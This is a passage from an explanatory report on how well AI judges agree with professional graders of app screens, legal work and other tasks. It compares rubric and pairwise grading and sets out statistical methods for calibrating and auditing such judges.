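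That shared difference isn't always a fault. In their last study, Lyu and colleagues had 1,195 people and the same six models rate the creativity of 15 Kickstarter products. Adding a sentence about context to a product's description raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average, by 0.29 when the sentence was about a prestigious brand, and by 0.33 when it was about fashionability. The models' ratings barely changed.

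The experiment can't show whether people were the biased judges here, because that depends on what the client wants the judge to measure. If brand has nothing to do with creativity, people were biased. But an advertising director might say that a campaign idea can't be judged apart from the brand and the market. Lyu and colleagues suggest that ignoring context could help when screening research proposals, where the applicant's status should not count, but hurt when a company is choosing products to sell.

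### How much each can explain in design

For app screens, one can put a rough limit on how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. GPT-5 disagreed with a given designer on 42.3% of pairs. Even a perfect judge that always picked the screen most designers prefer would disagree with individual designers fairly often. Under the beta-binomial model, with $B$ for the beta function, its expected agreement with a random designer is

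$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{4^{-a}}{a\,B(a,a)}$$

With $a \approx 1.52$, this comes to about 71%, so the perfect judge would still disagree 29% of the time. Differences between designers, and their own inconsistency, account for about 29 of GPT-5's 42 percentage points of disagreement. The other 13 include any bias, taste of its own or guessing. The same subtraction leaves about 9 points for a typical designer, since designers disagree with each other 37.6% of the time. These figures depend on the statistical model and on one panel of 20, but they suggest that bias can't explain most of the disagreement on app screens.

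The remaining 13 points are much harder to divide between bias and taste. A judge with strong, steady preferences, like the judges tested on marketing ideas, could be showing either one. Position bias probably explains part of the shortfall for small models on posters and logos. Self-preference might add to the shortfall when a model judges its own designs, but Yang and colleagues measured it only on text.

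Bias explains the disagreement much better than taste does when the judge has to find specific faults. Designers' tastes don't explain why a model passes a button that does nothing or overlooks text that runs off the screen. But nobody knows how often such faults determine which of two ordinary designs is better, so the detection rates can't be converted into a share of the 13 points. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the share may be small for overall ratings, because leading models followed the designers' average about as well as another designer would, even though they rarely diagnosed a planted flaw completely. A bank could reasonably use such a judge to rank login screens but would still need someone else to check them for faults.

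## How the way of asking changes agreement

Two designers might both prefer a bank's white login screen to the dark one, yet score it 6 and 8 out of 10. Pairwise comparison hides that difference, but it can't show whether either screen is good enough to release, as absolute scoring can. A rubric also lets the bank check the reasons one by one, but someone has to list in advance everything that matters.

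The most direct test of grading by comparison versus grading with a rubric comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (May 2026), practising lawyers graded the same kind of work both ways.

### Lawyers grading by rubric and by comparison

The study used 30 realistic law-firm tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task asked for a contract clause more favourable to the client, and another asked for questions to ask at a first client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers intended to be excellent, good or intermediate in quality.

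The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level. The lawyer either scored them with a rubric legal experts wrote for that task or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers switched methods with each task.

The researchers then pooled the lawyers' verdicts on each task by averaging the rubric scores and using a Bradley–Terry model to turn the comparisons into a ranking. They checked both results against the intended order. GPT-5.4 graded the same answers by rubric and by comparison.

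| | Lawyers, rubric | Lawyers, comparison | GPT-5.4, rubric | GPT-5.4, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 | -0.250 | 0.421 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 53% | 83% | 23% | 57% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 87% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.74 minutes | 1.92 minutes | – | – |

The lawyers' comparisons recovered most of the intended order, but their rubric scores did little better than chance. Differences in strictness can't explain the weak rubric results. Each lawyer scored all three levels on a task, so a strict lawyer lowered all three averages.

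The 0.908 describes a panel of about 17 lawyers per task, and a single lawyer could be much less reliable. If each lawyer independently picked the intended better answer in 64% of comparisons between neighbouring levels, a simple majority of 17 would be right about 88% of the time, which is the average rate in the table. Two such lawyers would agree on only about 54% of those pairs. The study can't confirm this rough calculation because no two lawyers compared the same pair of answers, but it shows that comparison can produce a good ranking even if individual graders disagree a lot.

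GPT-5.4 also agreed more with the lawyers when it judged by comparison than when it used a rubric, but the agreement was still weak. The correlation between its ranking and the lawyers' was 0.375 by comparison and 0.200 by rubric.

The time saving depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, so both methods need three judgments. For $n$ answers, comparing every pair takes $1.92 \times n(n-1)/2$ minutes at the median speeds, and scoring each answer with a rubric takes $4.74n$ minutes. Comparing every pair is therefore slower with six or more answers, and ten answers would take about 86 minutes instead of 47. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only some of the pairs. The rubric times don't include writing the rubric.

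### How the researchers made the quality order

The prompt for each answer listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. To create the three levels, the researchers set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The intended order therefore reflects the quality requested in the prompt, not grades given to the answers.

A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways to vary answer quality and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4 also compared answers from neighbouring levels. It preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 cases and "good" to "intermediate" in 67, so the levels overlapped considerably.

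This design probably favours comparison. Because all six qualities rise and fall together, an overall impression is enough to find the better answer. Real legal work is often uneven. A brief may be thorough but imprecise, for example, and a rubric may be better for judging such work. The prompt may also have given the better answers a recognisable style, which a reader could notice without weighing the legal substance. The paper acknowledges both problems. The AI check also used comparison, one of the two methods being tested, and the researchers report no similar check with rubrics.

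The rubrics may also have measured something different from what the quality labels describe. They awarded points for specific content, structure and style, and deducted them for invented or irrelevant material. Some had only two or three criteria, so an "intermediate" answer could meet them all. An "excellent" answer could lose points by saying more. That might explain why GPT-5.4's rubric scores put "excellent" above "good" on only 7 of the 30 tasks, when guessing would give about 15. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, since the researchers counted them as failures.

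The study gives good evidence that lawyers notice overall differences that these rubrics miss, but the size of the gap may differ in ordinary legal work. Nagl (2026) reviews methods for grading legal answers in *SoK* and accepts that comparing answers recovered the order better than rubrics did. He still recommends rubrics as the default for exams, because students can challenge a decision on a stated criterion more easily than a place in a ranking.

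### Plain and elaborate rubrics

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, April 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends giving the AI judge one plain rubric. This seems to point the other way, but all five methods it tested are forms of absolute scoring. The study left out pairwise comparison because a second answer isn't always available and some uses need a score.

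The plain method puts the whole rubric in a single prompt. The other four add steps:

- A model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- A model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- The judge checks one item at a time, and the results add up to a score.
- Software searches for the prompt wording that gives the smallest error on practice answers written by AI.

The researchers tried these with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on work that experts had already graded. All five models are old by late 2026. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the scoring scale. In the "split rubric" column, the rubric is split into sub-criteria for the first two rows and into single items for the last two.

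| Work | Plain rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split rubric | Tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Biology tasks done by AI agents | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

The plain rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of work, and tied for lowest in another. Its lead was often small, but some of the elaborate methods failed badly.

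The study's best-known result, a cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the plain rubric on stronger models with the same kind of rubric on weaker ones (GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model called Prometheus). Most of that gain therefore comes from using a better model. The evidence for the plain rubric itself is in comparisons like those in the table.

*JudgmentBench* and the RAND study can both be right, because one compares rubrics with pairwise comparison and the other compares rubrics with other rubrics. They also use different standards. Dev and colleagues measured how closely the judge matched experts who had used a numerical rubric. This shows how faithfully a judge applies a rubric, but not whether the rubric captures quality.

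Detailed criteria can help, despite the RAND result. The detailed criteria that helped the judges in *FigmaEval* came partly from designers, so they gave the judges new information. In the RAND study, a model mostly rearranged or expanded a rubric that the judge already had.

### Scales and prompts

The range of the scale can also affect agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026), 12 graduate students and six AI models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so only the range changed. The table shows the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the students' average score and the models' average.

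| Work | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale gave the highest agreement overall, but its lead over 0 to 100 was tiny, and the best scale varied with the kind of work. Each kind had only 25 items, so some of that variation may be chance. The kind of work affected agreement far more than the scale did. Agreement was high for sentence similarity on every scale, and much lower for summaries and chatbot answers. The raters were students, and none of the items involved visual design.

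In October 2026, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested a wider set of choices with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. The judges rated how positive or how toxic sentences were, using three levels of prompt detail and four scales. The study compared their ratings with crowdworkers' average ratings. Across all the combinations, the judges' average ratings were 0.11 points away from the crowdworkers' on a seven-point scale.

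The choices mattered more for toxicity, on which the crowdworkers also agreed less with each other (alpha of 0.68, versus 0.86 for positivity). Changing a single choice moved the judges' average by more than 0.2 points in 28% of cases for toxicity, but in only 3% for positivity. The main cause was a scale from -3 to 3, perhaps because the judges took its zero to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint. Longer prompts reduced this problem. The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, did slightly better than 1 to 7, which is another reason not to treat 0 to 5 as best for everything.

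The same judges also checked answers to difficult exam questions against a key. Two judges that differed only in their model gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all answers, but on 36.5% of the most ambiguous ones. Neither study tested whether this pattern extends to design, but if it does, the choice of model and prompt should matter more for judging visual style than for checking whether a label is present.

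### Asking which version to deliver to a client

For *UI-Bench* (August 2025), Jung and colleagues asked professionals which website they would be more likely to deliver to a client, rather than which they liked more, to keep personal taste out of the judgments.

It is unknown whether this raised agreement. The participants made 4,075 comparisons, but the paper doesn't report how often two of them agreed on the same pair, and it doesn't test another question for comparison. The win rates of the ten website builders, which ranged from 38.9% to 67.5%, don't measure agreement either. Designers could agree closely on every pair of sites and still produce similar win rates if each builder did well on different briefs.

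Jung and colleagues also cite reliabilities of about 0.95 to 0.97 for school assessment by comparison. Those figures apply to a final ranking based on many votes, not to agreement between individual graders.

The client question could even add disagreement, because a designer who works for banks and one who works for nightclubs may imagine very different clients. The question also covers more than looks, since a designer might refuse to deliver a beautiful site with a broken menu. A proper test would ask half the designers the client question and the other half the liking question about the same pairs, then compare agreement within each half.

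### Agreement from a narrower question

Changing the format can raise agreement by helping graders see the same thing. In *UI-Bench*, participants had to view each page in full before voting, so nobody voted after seeing only the top. Graded examples in a prompt can show an AI judge how generously an expert scores. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* suggests that designers disagree partly because they must often choose between two flawed screens with different strengths. Experts agreed more often when comparing a screen with a designer's revision of it, which avoids some of that problem.

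A format can also raise agreement by leaving out what people disagree about. Suppose the bank's rubric has three checks, each worth one point, and omits visual style. Two designers grade the white and dark screens:

| | Designer 1: white / dark | Designer 2: white / dark |
|---|---|---|
| Password field has a label | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Main button is readable | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Wrong password brings up a clear message | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
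| **Rubric total** | **3 / 2** | **3 / 2** |
| Visual style, out of 3 (not in the rubric) | 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| **Total with style** | **6 / 3** | **4 / 5** |

Using the rubric, the designers agree that the white screen scores higher, but Designer 2 still thinks the dark one is better overall. An AI judge could match both rubric totals by reading the code, without seeing the colours.

The effect can be large. Let $w$ be the share of the variation in each designer's overall scores that comes from checkable features, with the rest coming from style. Let $r_c$ and $r_s$ be the correlations between two designers' scores on each part. If the two parts are independent, the designers' overall scores correlate at

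$$w\,r_c + (1-w)\,r_s$$

With $w = 0.3$, $r_c = 0.9$ and $r_s = 0.1$, the correlation between the designers is 0.34. Dropping style raises it to 0.9, but the rubric total then correlates at only $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ with each designer's own overall judgment.

In studies of other kinds of work, agreement depends strongly on the criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges agreed with a majority of three experts 78–84% of the time on which research plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out. Jung and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier benchmark. Its automated tests agreed with experts about 90% of the time, but on specific interface behaviours rather than overall taste.

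Asking about a narrower quality isn't enough to make graders agree closely. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), 17 people with design training compared interfaces for usability alone, and their alpha was only 0.308. The designers recruited by Deng and colleagues reviewed shared criteria and example pages first, but still agreed only modestly on each visual quality. Agreement seems to rise mainly when graders can check the answer.

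A narrow rubric can also penalise good work that its author did not foresee. Under German examination law, Nagl explains, an examiner may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer. Two graders who follow the model answer closely could agree perfectly and both break that rule. Similarly, in design, a rubric that requires a large "Sign in" button would fail a screen that safely signs customers in with their face.

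Agreement between graders who share a rubric can't show whether the rubric helped them or only narrowed the question. In *WebDevJudge*, where agreement was much higher with a rubric, the rubric may have done both. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers who scored the same answer by rubric agreed moderately, at 0.442, although the pooled scores barely followed the intended order.

Rubric scores are better checked against verdicts from people who didn't use the rubric. *FigmaEval* compared its judges' total scores with designers' choices between whole designs, so the detailed criteria couldn't raise agreement just by changing what the designers judged. The bank could do the same by asking designers which login screen they would choose overall before showing them the rubric.

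## Calibrating and auditing an AI judge with professional grades

Suppose the bank's designers have graded some of its login screens. The bank can use their grades to correct the judge's score for each screen, to correct an overall figure such as the share of screens that pass, or to decide whether the judge may replace a designer. These tasks need different methods, and a judge can do well at one and badly at another. For example, the corrected pass rate may be nearly right even if the judge often passes the wrong screens.

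### Correcting individual scores

To correct scores, a researcher has professionals grade a random sample of work that the judge has also graded, then fits a map from the judge's scores to theirs. The simplest map is a straight line. If the judge gives a screen the score $a$, the corrected score is

$$\hat h = \bar h + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_a}\,(a - \bar a)$$

Here $\bar h$ and $\bar a$ are the professionals' and the judge's average scores in the sample, $s_h$ and $s_a$ are the standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This invented example has only five screens, far fewer than a real sample would need:

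| Login screen | Judge | Designer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 8.6 |

The judge scored one point too high on average. The correction removes that bias and reduces the average error from 1.0 to 0.68 points. But the designer prefers screen 2 to screen 3, and screen 3 still has the higher corrected score. Any correction that always turns a higher raw score into a higher corrected score leaves the order unchanged, so Kendall's tau stays the same. In the patent study, such a correction could have fixed the judge's inflated scores for figures but not its poor ranking of claims.

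*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of AI models that flag harmful content, shows the same limit. Rescaling the models' confidence made their stated probabilities more accurate but did not change their decisions or how those decisions ranked by confidence.

The straight line also pulls scores towards the middle, because the corrected scores have only $r$ times the professionals' spread. Suppose designers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 9% of screens would reach a pass mark of 8. If the judge's correlation with the designers is 0.5, only about 0.4% of the corrected scores would reach it. If the bank leaves $r$ out of the formula, the corrected scores have the designers' full spread and about the right number of screens pass. However, the typical error rises from 1.3 to 1.5 points, and many of the screens that pass will still be ones the designers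 would score below 8.

A correction may not carry over to other work or other people. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a separate correction for each metric and domain. A linear correction worked well for retail conversations, where both judges' correlations with people were above 0.9. It also worked best on metrics where the choice of human grader made little difference. Design graders differ a lot in strictness, so a correction fitted to one designer's grades may give scores that are too high or too low for another.

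### Correcting a pass rate or win rate

To find out which design model more often produces acceptable screens, a bank needs a pass rate for each model, not an accurate score for every screen. It can adjust the judge's pass rate with the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, a 1978 formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The formula requires two facts about the judge, both measured on work that professionals have graded. *Sensitivity* is the share of the work professionals pass that the judge also passes. *Specificity* is the share of the work professionals fail that the judge also fails. The judge's observed pass rate combines correct passes and mistaken ones:

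$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 1,000 login screens, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The corrected rate is

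$$\frac{0.62 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.32}{0.60} \approx 0.53$$

The designers would have passed about 53% of the screens. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge with the same error rates gives a pass rate that is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. The formula also works for win rates, with "designers prefer model A" in place of "designers pass the screen".

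If the bank only wants to rank the models, it may not need the correction. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a model with a higher true rate also gets a higher observed rate, as long as the judge beats chance and makes errors at the same rates for every model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that under mild assumptions even weak judges can recover the true ranking from two-way verdicts, but that this guarantee doesn't hold with three or more grades.

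### Why weak judges make the correction unreliable

The denominator of the formula magnifies sampling error. When sensitivity and specificity both equal the judge's accuracy $q$, any error in the observed rate grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2q - 1}$$

The correction multiplies the standard error by about 1.4 when the judge is 85% accurate, 2.5 at 70% and 12.5 at 54%. The best off-the-shelf judge of posters and logos is roughly 54% accurate. If a judge grades 400 screens and passes about half, its observed pass rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correction raises that to 3.6 points at 85% accuracy, 6.3 at 70% and 31 at 54%.

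Errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity add to this. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled items in each of two conditions, the corrected difference between them could be anywhere from -14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

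When the true rate is low, false positives can make up much of the rate observed by even a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to find similar points in different reviews of scientific papers. The judge would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. An observed rate of 5% therefore corrects to about 2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

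### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a total without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average on a large sample and adds the average difference between the professionals and the judge on a small one:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar a_{\text{large}} + (\bar h_{\text{small}} - \bar a_{\text{small}})$$

Suppose the judge again passes 62% of 1,000 screens. On another 100 screens, chosen at random from the same batch, the judge passes 61 and the designers pass 52. The estimate of the designers' pass rate is $0.62 + (0.52 - 0.61) = 0.53$.

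A weak judge can make this estimate noisier than the designers' own grades. A tuned version avoids that by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar h_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{large}} - \bar a_{\text{small}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. For balanced two-way verdicts and unlimited judge labels, the best weight is $2q - 1$, and 100 professional labels become worth

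$$\frac{100}{1 - (2q-1)^2}$$

The table shows how many professional labels would be needed without a judge to match the precision of 100 labels used with each method. The figures follow from the variance formulas for the three methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Judge's accuracy | Rogan–Gladen | Plain prediction-powered inference | Tuned version |
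|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 96 | 167 | 196 |
| 70% | 19 | 83 | 119 |
| 54% | less than 1 | 54 | 101 |

In this balanced case, the tuned version is always worth 100 labels more than Rogan–Gladen. Both methods use the designers' labels to measure the judge's errors, but the tuned version also uses them directly, as a small survey of the true rate.

The gain is large when the judge is 85% accurate and nearly disappears at 54%. On app screens, a judge that predicted votes as well as another designer does (62.4%) would make 100 labels as useful as about 107. A judge that always picked the screen most designers prefer would predict about 71% of votes and make 100 labels as useful as about 121. When the bank estimates how often designers prefer one model's screens, even an excellent judge can't greatly reduce the number of votes needed on close pairs.

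Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the labelled sample. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rates were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. Using the judges' verdicts without correction was worse. In some cases, the interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

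The tuned version was clearly the best of these corrections, but the judges probably added nothing. Each labelled sample had 41 to 49 human votes, which alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' sensitivity and specificity averaged only 57–73%, so the theory also predicts little benefit.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Rogan–Gladen. Even when the true rate is 50%, the judge must be about 85% accurate for the correction to give a more precise estimate than the same human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did.

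Human labels can be more useful than additional judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a correction based on how often each judge wrongly passes or fails an answer. With five sets of human-labelled data, the correction reduced the maximum error to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of 14 models.

### When the labels come from different work

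Prediction-powered inference requires the small sample to represent the work the bank wants to measure. Suppose designers passed half of last year's screens and would pass 80% of this year's. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would have passed 60% last year, 10 points too many, and would pass 78% this year. Prediction-powered inference with last year's sample would subtract those 10 points and give 68% instead of the true 80%. Rogan–Gladen gives 80% because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

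However, error rates often change when a different model makes the work. Suppose the bank measures its judge on screens by model A and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. Model B makes prettier screens, and the judge passes more of its faulty ones, so specificity on B's screens is only 65%. Designers would pass 60% of A's screens and 55% of B's. If the bank uses A's error rates to correct the judge's results for both models, it will estimate pass rates of 60% for A and 68% for B, and choose the worse model.

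*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal in real data. Two AI judges marked exam answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In the subject where the judges did worse, using one model's error rates for both put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

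A design team's safest approach is usually to have designers label a new random sample of each model's work and use the tuned method. The team can save money by reusing old labels, but only if it has checked that the judge's error rates have not changed.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a professional

An accurate pass rate doesn't justify using the judge to choose individual screens. For that decision, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items, and the researcher then follows these steps:

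1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people whose verdict the judge matches, and the share that the left-out person matches.
2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and how often that person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a *cost-benefit margin* from the person's rate, because the judge is cheaper. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the result.
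4. Repeat this for every person, and adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons.
5. Let the judge replace people if it wins against at least half of them.

For numerical scores, the test uses the size of the differences instead of exact matches.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Expert time costs more, so they accept a larger loss of quality in return for saving it. Suppose a judge does better than a designer on 22 of 100 pairs, worse on 26 and equally well on 52. Its rate is 0.74 and the designer's is 0.78. If $\bar d$ is the difference of 0.04, $s$ is its standard deviation across pairs (about 0.695), and $\varepsilon$ is the margin, the test statistic is

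$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.04 - 0.2}{0.695/\sqrt{100}} \approx -2.3$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.01, so this comparison would count as a win for the judge before adjusting for multiple tests, even though the designer did slightly better. It would not count as a win with the crowdworker margin of 0.1. As with equivalence testing, the choice of margin can decide the result. In the study's data, nearly every judge failed with margins below 0.05 and passed with margins above 0.3.

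Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the best prompting method, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. No model passed on the tenth, a set of votes from MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the original claim of human-level agreement, though each person in that set had judged only about 82 items.

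The results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that an overall pass would have hidden.

An AI judge can also get a misleading pass when most of the human grades are the same. People gave news summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B also gave the top score unusually often and passed on consistency, although its scores correlated only 0.12 with people's across the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for such uneven grades and recommend also reporting how well the people agree with each other.

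### The test when designers disagree

The expert margin is too generous for close design choices. Suppose three designers each choose between two screens, and we compare the AI judge and one designer with the other two. If those two disagree, the judge and the first designer each match one of them, so they tie. If those two agree, the first designer matches both or neither.

All three designers agree on $(3g-1)/2$ of pairs. A judge that tosses a coin matches two agreeing designers on $g/2$ of pairs. The left-out designer's average advantage over the coin is therefore

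$$\frac{3g-1}{2} - \frac{g}{2} = g - \frac{1}{2}$$

That is only 0.124 for app screens and 0.076 for posters and logos. Both are below the expert margin of 0.2, so a judge that chose by coin flip would pass if the designers graded enough pairs, and would almost always pass with 300 poster pairs. Calderon and colleagues advise a margin of 0.1 or less when people agree poorly, but even 0.1 would be too large for the posters.

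A newer version of the test mostly avoids this problem. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw a random sample of items, take a few human verdicts on each, and replace one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if the panel's Krippendorff's alpha doesn't fall by more than a margin. If the default margin applies to panels of three, it is

$$0.1 \times (1 - \alpha)$$

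where $\alpha$ is the agreement among the humans. Replacing one of three app designers with a coin would lower alpha by about 0.165, more than double the margin of 0.075. For posters, the drop would be 0.101 against a margin of 0.085, so the coin fails narrowly. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes the posters as a whole.

Passing the test is still a modest achievement. By the same calculation, a judge could pass on app screens if it agreed with designers about 57% of the time, compared with 62.4% for another designer. GPT-5, at 57.7%, would be close to the threshold. The test also applies only to replacing one member of the panel. A panel of only AI judges could perform much worse, because the judges would share many of their errors.

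Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the standard prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. The test doesn't require the same people to grade every item, so it suits a company with many designers who can each spare an hour.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

Companies that already use AI judges have run into more basic problems. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether an AI system had correctly turned questions into database queries. The judge's agreement with human labels was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04. A different model used as the judge reached 0.72 on a small sample.

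MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had AI judges that were too strict. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 AI judges that each look for one kind of fault, such as a false claim or an answer that ends abruptly. Over six months, a larger set of the company's judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second AI judge confirmed only 6% of those failures.

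When faults are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 has a fault, and a judge flags every faulty answer and 1% of the sound ones, about 9% of its flags are right.

The company ran some judges several times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it. It also chose a suitable model for each kind of fault and rewrote rubrics to fail only clear and serious cases. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and *precision*, the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

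A judge can reduce false alarms by missing more real faults, so Rohlfs and colleagues built 570 severe cases to test for this. The final judges caught all of them, but this is little evidence of how well they catch moderate faults. If a judge catches a borderline fault 90% of the time and its runs are independent, three runs will all catch it only 73% of the time. That is acceptable for deciding which answers analysts should read, but the researchers say it would be wrong for a system that blocks harmful content immediately.

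The jump in precision is also less certain than it sounds. The company tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them. Staff checked the 88 later flags by hand but used both fixed rules and human review for the earlier ones. Rohlfs and colleagues did not validate the judges against independent human labels for ordinary work. They changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

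### Google's guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises teams to run a judge several times on the same work to see whether its scores are stable, and to compare it with experts using a chance-corrected measure. Google also recommends using separate judges for separate criteria, and at least two different models.

Only comparison with experts can establish that a judge is right. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal, without immediate human review, when evaluation quality is getting worse. This may work if one model changes, but it will miss errors the models share.

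### An audit for a design team

The bank could audit a judge that compares login screens as follows:

1. Write down what the judge will decide and set the pass marks before anyone votes. Sorting drafts for a designer to review requires less accuracy than choosing the screen to release.
2. Recruit five designers who do similar work for similar clients. None of them should have written the judge's rubric or supplied its examples.
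3. Choose 400 pairs at random from the work that the judge will really grade. Prepare a separate set of screens with planted faults, along with clean ones to catch false alarms.
4. Have all five designers judge every pair alone, in random order, without seeing the judge's verdict. Repeat about 40 pairs a week later to measure how consistent each designer is.
5. Run the judge on every pair in both orders. If its verdict changes, count half a point, and report how often this happens.
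6. Compare the judge with each designer in turn, using the majority of the other four as the standard.
7. Report the pairs on which the designers were unanimous separately from those on which they split.

Hiding the judge's verdict from human graders matters because seeing it can influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its own labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* proposes having experts grade independently, then comparing judge–expert agreement with agreement between experts, but it has not yet carried out that stage.

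Having every designer judge every pair is expensive, but if no pairs are shared, a team using the bank can't tell whether the AI judge is poor or the designers disagree with each other. If each designer spends half a minute on a pair and earns $90 an hour, as in the poster study, 400 pairs would cost about $1,500. A larger team could instead have any three designers judge each pair and use the test by Omar and colleagues, if the designers agree well enough.

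The right pass mark depends on how closely the designers agree. If they agree as often as those who compared app screens, the beta-binomial model used earlier predicts the following:

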